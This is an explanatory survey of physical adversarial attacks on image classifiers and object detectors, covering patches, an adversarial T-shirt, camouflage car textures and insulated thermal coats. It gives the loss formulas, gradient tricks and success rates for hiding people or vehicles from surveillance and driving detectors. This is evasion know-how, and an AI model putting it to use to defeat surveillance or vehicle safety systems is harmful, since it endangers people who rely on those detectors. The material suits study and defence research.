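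A real patch needs more area, because the attacker doesn't know where it will lie or what will surround it. Brown and colleagues therefore solved:

maximise over p: the average over x, l and t of log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

Here A scales and rotates the patch p as t specifies, then pastes it into the image x at position l, and ŷ is the target class. The formula extends expectation over transformation (EOT) by also averaging over images, which keeps the pattern from depending on one background.

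"Adversarial Patch" optimised patches for the class "toaster" on five ImageNet classifiers together, on single classifiers, and on four of the five with the fifth held out as a black-box target. Patches of each size were pasted at random positions into 400 test images. A photograph of a real toaster did much worse than the optimised patches, so the patches did not work just by looking like a toaster. The paper reports success rates only as curves, without exact figures.

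For the physical test, Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on a table next to a banana. The classifier VGG16 had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the patch it chose "toaster" with 99%. They report this result for a single scene, and VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch. The patch worked against a phone app with an unknown classifier only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not restricted the patch to printable colours, which may have weakened it.

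The patch kept much of its effectiveness when disguised as a tie-dye peace sign. One way to disguise a patch is to reuse the epsilon limit, but measure it from the picture the patch should resemble instead of from the scene.

Adversarial training with a small epsilon offers no guarantee against a patch, because a patch's pixels can take any value. *PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a certified defence, which can prove for a given image that no patch within stated limits would change the label. But it covers image classifiers, while most later patch attacks target detectors.

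### Hiding a person from a detector

*DPatch* (2018) extended adversarial patches from classifiers to object detectors. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a patch placed anywhere in a picture can make a detector miss all the objects in it, and patches made on YOLO cut that detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 65.70% to 0.02%. This was worse than Brown and colleagues had predicted. They thought a classifier was easy to distract because it must give one label to a picture with several objects in it, and they expected a detector to report a toaster at the patch and still find everything else.

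In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a patch for a person to hold in front of the body. People vary in appearance far more than stop signs do because their clothing, build and pose differ, so the team used photographs of many different people. They ran YOLOv2 on each photograph, pasted the patch at a fixed place within every box labelled "person", and randomly varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast.

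For each candidate box, YOLOv2 outputs an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object, and a score for each class. The loss was

L = α · NPS + β · TV + the highest objectness in the picture

with the non-printability score and total variation from the eyeglass attack. Their version of the non-printability score uses the distance to the nearest printable colour instead of the product of all distances, so it also penalises moderate colours.

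They compared three targets for the attack: objectness, the "person" score, and the product of the two. The table shows the share of people YOLOv2 still detected when they pasted the patches into test photographs:

| Patch | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% figure is guaranteed because YOLOv2's own detections on the clean photographs served as the correct answers. The noise patch is the more useful control because it separates the effect of covering part of the body, which accounts for about 13 points of the drop, from the effect of the optimised pattern, which accounts for another 61.

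Lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, made by minimizing the product of the class and objectness scores, resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch depends on the detector having been trained on that class, whereas the objectness score is not specific to any class.

Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the printed patch and reported that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but gave no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. They suggested that simulating clothing realistically would make it possible to print such a pattern on a T-shirt.

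### A T-shirt that folds

Scaling and rotation keep straight lines straight, but a shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, modelled the wrinkles with a thin plate spline, a smooth warp fixed by a set of control points. It moves a point (x, y) sideways by

a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + c₁U(r₁) + c₂U(r₂) + … + cₙU(rₙ), with U(r) = r² log r

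where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th control point, and a second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The coefficients carry each control point exactly to its observed position and bend the surface as little as possible in between. To learn how cloth really deforms, Xu and colleagues used a shirt with a checkerboard pattern, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes. During optimisation, the program warps the pattern in these ways before pasting it onto a person.

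Against YOLOv2, the attack succeeded 74% of the time digitally and 57% with a real shirt. An earlier patch printed on a T-shirt succeeded only 18% of the time. The two patterns differ in more than how they account for folding, so some of the improvement may not come from the spline.

A pattern on the chest goes out of view when the wearer turns. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that the T-shirt works only from the front and that flat patterns usually work up to about 50 degrees to either side. Some later clothing fooled detectors from many angles with patterns designed in two dimensions, but a 3D model of the garment or vehicle simulates those angles more realistically.

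### How the gradient reaches a car's paint

Attacks on vehicles optimise the texture of a 3D model, as the turtle's makers did. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, describe the steps from texture to loss. For a camera position φ, each rendered pixel Cₚ is a weighted mix of pixels from the texture T:

Cₚ = Σ wₚₖ(φ) · Tₖ, summed over the texture pixels k

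A mask S, equal to 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere, then combines the car with a background B:

Iₚ = Sₚ · Cₚ + (1 − Sₚ) · Bₚ

The detector takes the image I and produces the loss L. Applying the chain rule backwards through these steps gives the gradient for one texture pixel:

∂L/∂Tₖ = Σ (∂L/∂Iₚ) · Sₚ · wₚₖ(φ), summed over the image pixels p

The first factor is the input gradient that FGSM uses. The other two depend only on the car's shape and the camera's position, not on the paint.

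The formula also shows when an update will be weak. A texture pixel gets no gradient when no image pixel samples it, even if it faces the camera. Gradients from different views can also cancel when the attacker adds them.

### Uneven sampling and conflicting views

Suppose a car door covers 100 by 100 texture pixels. Close up, it fills 100 by 100 image pixels, and every texture pixel receives a gradient. From five times as far away, it fills only 20 by 20. If each image pixel takes its color from one texture pixel, only 4% of the door's texture pixels receive a gradient, and the rest stay unchanged. Distant views therefore change isolated dots, and a view from a slightly different distance changes different ones. Close up, the resulting texture can look like speckle instead of a coherent pattern.

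Liang and colleagues fill these gaps by giving each unsampled texture pixel the gradient of the nearest sampled one, provided it lies within a radius τ. For example, if only the second and seventh pixels in a row of ten have gradients, 0.4 and −0.2, then with a τ of 2, pixels 1 to 4 receive 0.4, pixels 5 to 9 receive −0.2, and pixel 10 stays at zero. If τ is too large, gradients are copied to parts of the surface where they don't belong, and the attack gets weaker again.

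Part of this problem seems to come from the renderer. A real camera pixel collects light from the whole area it covers, which here is a block of five by five texture pixels. A renderer that averaged the block would give each of the 25 texture pixels a share of the gradient and leave no gaps.

The second correction deals with conflicts between views. Suppose two texture pixels are visible from two positions. From the front, where the car is harder to hide, the change that lowers the loss fastest is (1, 0). From the side, it is (−0.8, 0.6). The plain average is (0.1, 0.3), because the two changes nearly cancel on the first pixel. To a first approximation, this step lowers the loss by only 0.1 in each view.

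Liang and colleagues sort the views by loss, hardest first, and remove from each gradient any part that lies along the gradients already processed. The side view's change becomes (0, 0.6), and the new average is (0.5, 0.3). This lowers the loss by 0.5 from the front, which is the harder view, but raises it by 0.22 from the side. If the side then becomes the harder view, the order reverses at the next step. The subtraction also stops near-duplicate views from counting twice, because it leaves little of the second gradient.

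MIM adds up gradients from successive steps, and its ensemble version averages the models' logits, so opposing components cancel. This suits an attack that should ignore the peculiarities of any one model. On a car, however, the cancellation may prevent the pattern from ever working from one side.

Liang and colleagues used YOLOv3 to make their texture and tested it in a driving simulator. The table shows average precision, where a lower value means a stronger attack. The attacker had no access to Faster R-CNN.

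| Version | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 11.75% | 40.95% |
| Copied gradients only | 3.45% | 18.33% |
| Conflict removal only | 8.63% | 31.63% |
| Both | 2.16% | 14.57% |

Filling the gaps helped much more than resolving conflicts, but it added 18% to the time per step, compared with under 5% for resolving conflicts. The two detectors scored 90.17% and 95.68% on an unpainted car. RAUCA, the best earlier attack in the comparison, reduced those scores to 13.19% and 23.34%. The new texture also did better than RAUCA on four other unseen detectors, which scored between 6.28% and 28.25% against the new texture.

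The average obscures the pattern's weakness at low camera angles. With the camera level with the car, YOLOv3 still scored 12.53%, but from 15 degrees upwards it scored zero. Liang and colleagues attribute the low-angle detections to the unpainted tyres, which are visible from low down and let the detector recognise the car. A camera on another vehicle sits at about that height, so the pattern is weakest in the view that matters most for driving. From 60 degrees above, YOLOv3 scored only 45.30% even on the unpainted car.

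For a physical test, Liang and colleagues printed the pattern on a small scale model. The attack was weaker than in simulation, and again weakest from low angles. Average precision fell as the camera moved away, but they attribute this at least partly to the detector's difficulty with distant objects. They report these results only in a graph.

Defences that find and remove a patch don't transfer easily to this kind of attack, because removing a pattern that covers most of the car also removes most of the car from the image.

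### Attacking three stages of one detector

A pattern made on one detector often fails on another. One response is to attack more parts of the same detector. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that lowering the confidence score alone leaves the detector's other parts free to compensate. Their patch, TriPatch, uses three losses:

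- The average confidence of the boxes labelled "person".
- The overlap of each such box with the person's true position, multiplied by its confidence.
- The overlap between pairs of high-scoring boxes, multiplied by both confidences.

The third loss concerns non-maximum suppression, the deletion of overlapping boxes, which ShapeShifter also had to deal with. Yan and colleagues say their loss makes boxes delete each other, but minimising it pushes the boxes apart, so the detector would delete fewer of them. The highest-scoring box survives in any case. If the loss helps, it may be because it also lowers the confidences it multiplies. Yan and colleagues report that removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

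Each patch was made on a single detector and then tried on seven others, with each detector's output on clean photographs taken as 100%. The paper's text and its results table disagree about which axis shows the detector under attack. The text is more plausible, because the table's headings would mean that a patch made on YOLOv2 fools YOLOv9 better than one made on YOLOv9 itself. If the text is right, patches made on other detectors left YOLOv9 with an mAP of 14.83% to 25.68% on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, compared with 6.95% for its own patch. Faster R-CNN's mAP stayed higher, at 32.21% to 44.25%.

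TriPatch beat all five earlier methods in every comparison on the detector it was made on, though its margin over the 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues was sometimes small. YOLOv4 scored 19.67% against that patch and 18.87% against TriPatch, while YOLOv8 scored 16.24% and 7.42%. Yan and colleagues didn't report results for a random-noise patch, so it is unclear how much of the drop in scores comes from covering the body.

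In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch at three distances and three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues describe the success rates as high but report them only in a figure. The largest distance was 1.5 metres, and most surveillance cameras are much farther than that from the people they film.

### One texture for four detectors

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* optimises a car's texture on four detectors at once. To choose them, it compares the input gradients of many candidate detectors, starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the detector least like those already chosen. This selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt and two transformers, Swin-T and ViTDet. In a test with only two detectors, textures optimised on the closely related Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN transferred much worse than those optimised on more varied pairs.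 Adding a fifth detector hardly helped.

The loss lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its label. It also flattens the detectors' internal activations over the car, on the theory that different networks share intermediate features even when their outputs differ. Without this second part, the success rate against unseen detectors fell by 13 to 15 percentage points.

The four gradients still have to become one update. The attack divides the texture into small blocks, because the detectors may agree about the roof and disagree about a door. Within each block, it places the detectors' gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix G and computes

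G′ = √λ̄ · G · V Σ^(−1/2) Vᵀ

where V and Σ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of GᵀG, and λ̄ is their average eigenvalue. The columns of G′ are perpendicular to each other and equally long. The attack adds them up with more weight on the detectors that are hardest to fool.

Alignment gives the same direction as a plain average when the two gradients have equal length and weight, but it helps when one is much longer. Suppose the two changes from the earlier example now belong to two detectors, and the first is ten times as long, giving (10, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The plain average, (4.6, 0.3), lowers the first detector's loss by 46 but raises the second's by 3.5. After alignment, a step of similar length lowers the first detector's loss by 33 and raises the second's by only 0.3.

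The paper also claims that the combined step gets shorter where the detectors disagree strongly, but the formula doesn't support this. The average eigenvalue depends on the gradients' lengths, not on the angles between them.

The clearest evidence for the alignment comes from attacking two tasks at once. The texture had to fool both the detector Swin-T and KNet, a network that outlines objects pixel by pixel. On an unaltered car, Swin-T's average precision was 93.78%, and the overlap score for KNet's outline was 83.80%. Adding the two losses lowered these to 57.12% and 59.35%. With alignment they fell to 46.59% and 37.91%, so the attack became stronger on both tasks.

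In simulation, the attack succeeded 76.81% of the time on the four detectors used to make it, 82.08% on unseen convolutional networks and 79.99% on unseen transformers. An attack counts as a success if the detector's confidence falls below 50%.

The attack worked better on unseen models, which is unusual, and the selection method may be part of the reason. The unseen detectors came from the same candidate pool as the four the attacker used, so their gradients had influenced the choice of those four. Choosing the four least similar models also tends to leave behind models that resemble one of them. A detector from outside the pool would be a stricter test. Success rates were about 10 points lower on a physical scale model than in simulation.

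### Clothing for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat, so ink makes little difference to the image. Zhu and colleagues attached squares of insulating material to the inside of a coat. The squares block body heat and appear dark in the image, while the coat looks ordinary to people. For each square, the attacker can choose only its two position coordinates and its angle, not its colour.

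Zhu and colleagues built 3D models of a person and a coat and covered them with real thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. The loss is the highest objectness score among boxes that overlap the person, plus a term that keeps the squares from piling up. The gradient passes through the renderer, as it does for a car, but also continues past the texture to each square's position and angle.

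They tested the coat on eight volunteers, who turned on the spot at three distances from the camera. The 100 videos gave 6,000 images. The table shows how often YOLOv9, whose weights the attackers knew, missed the wearer:

| Clothing | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Squares placed at random | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Squares placed by the attack | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

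The random squares make this experiment stronger than most physical tests because they use the same amount of insulation, so the real-world difference of more than 50 points comes from the arrangement. Zhu and colleagues had already found that fully insulated clothing works poorly, which also suggests that hiding heat is not enough.

The coat worked from every side, but its effect dropped quickly beyond eight metres. When standing wearers crossed their arms and covered part of the pattern, the success rate fell from 81.06% to 60.79%. Hot weather also weakened the attack, because the squares warmed to nearly body temperature. A YOLOv9 detection counted only if its confidence score was at least 70%, and a lower threshold would have reduced the success rates.

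The pattern made on YOLOv9 transferred poorly. In simulation, it hid the wearer from nine other detectors between 26.27% and 58.36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then made a second pattern on YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a transformer, by adding the three losses without correcting for conflicting gradients. Success on the same nine detectors rose to between 70.35% and 81.03%. With real coats, the rate rose from 18.55% to 57.29% on DINO, another transformer, and from 39.22% to 68.04% on Mask R-CNN.

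Plain addition, which is close to what MIM's ensembles do, can therefore bring much of the benefit of using several models. Resolving conflicts may matter more for a car texture, or for detectors combined with networks that do another task. Transfer is also easier here because several of the nine detectors are closely related to the three used to make the pattern.

Zhu and colleagues also tried nine defences in simulation, where the attack's success rate without a defence was 86.38%. The most effective was training YOLOv9 on a set in which one image in ten showed the attack, but this lowered the rate by only 11.28 points. A larger share would have reduced average precision on ordinary images by over 10 points. Training with randomly placed dark squares lowered the success rate by 9.18 points. Three methods built to find or remove patches, SAC, PAD and DIFFender, lowered it by 8.67 to 10.27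 points, and smoothing the image lowered it by 4.52.

These results probably understate how well patch removal works against a single printed patch, because the coat spreads many small, plain squares over the whole body. But the attackers had not adapted their pattern to any of the defences, and doing so might restore some of the attack's success.
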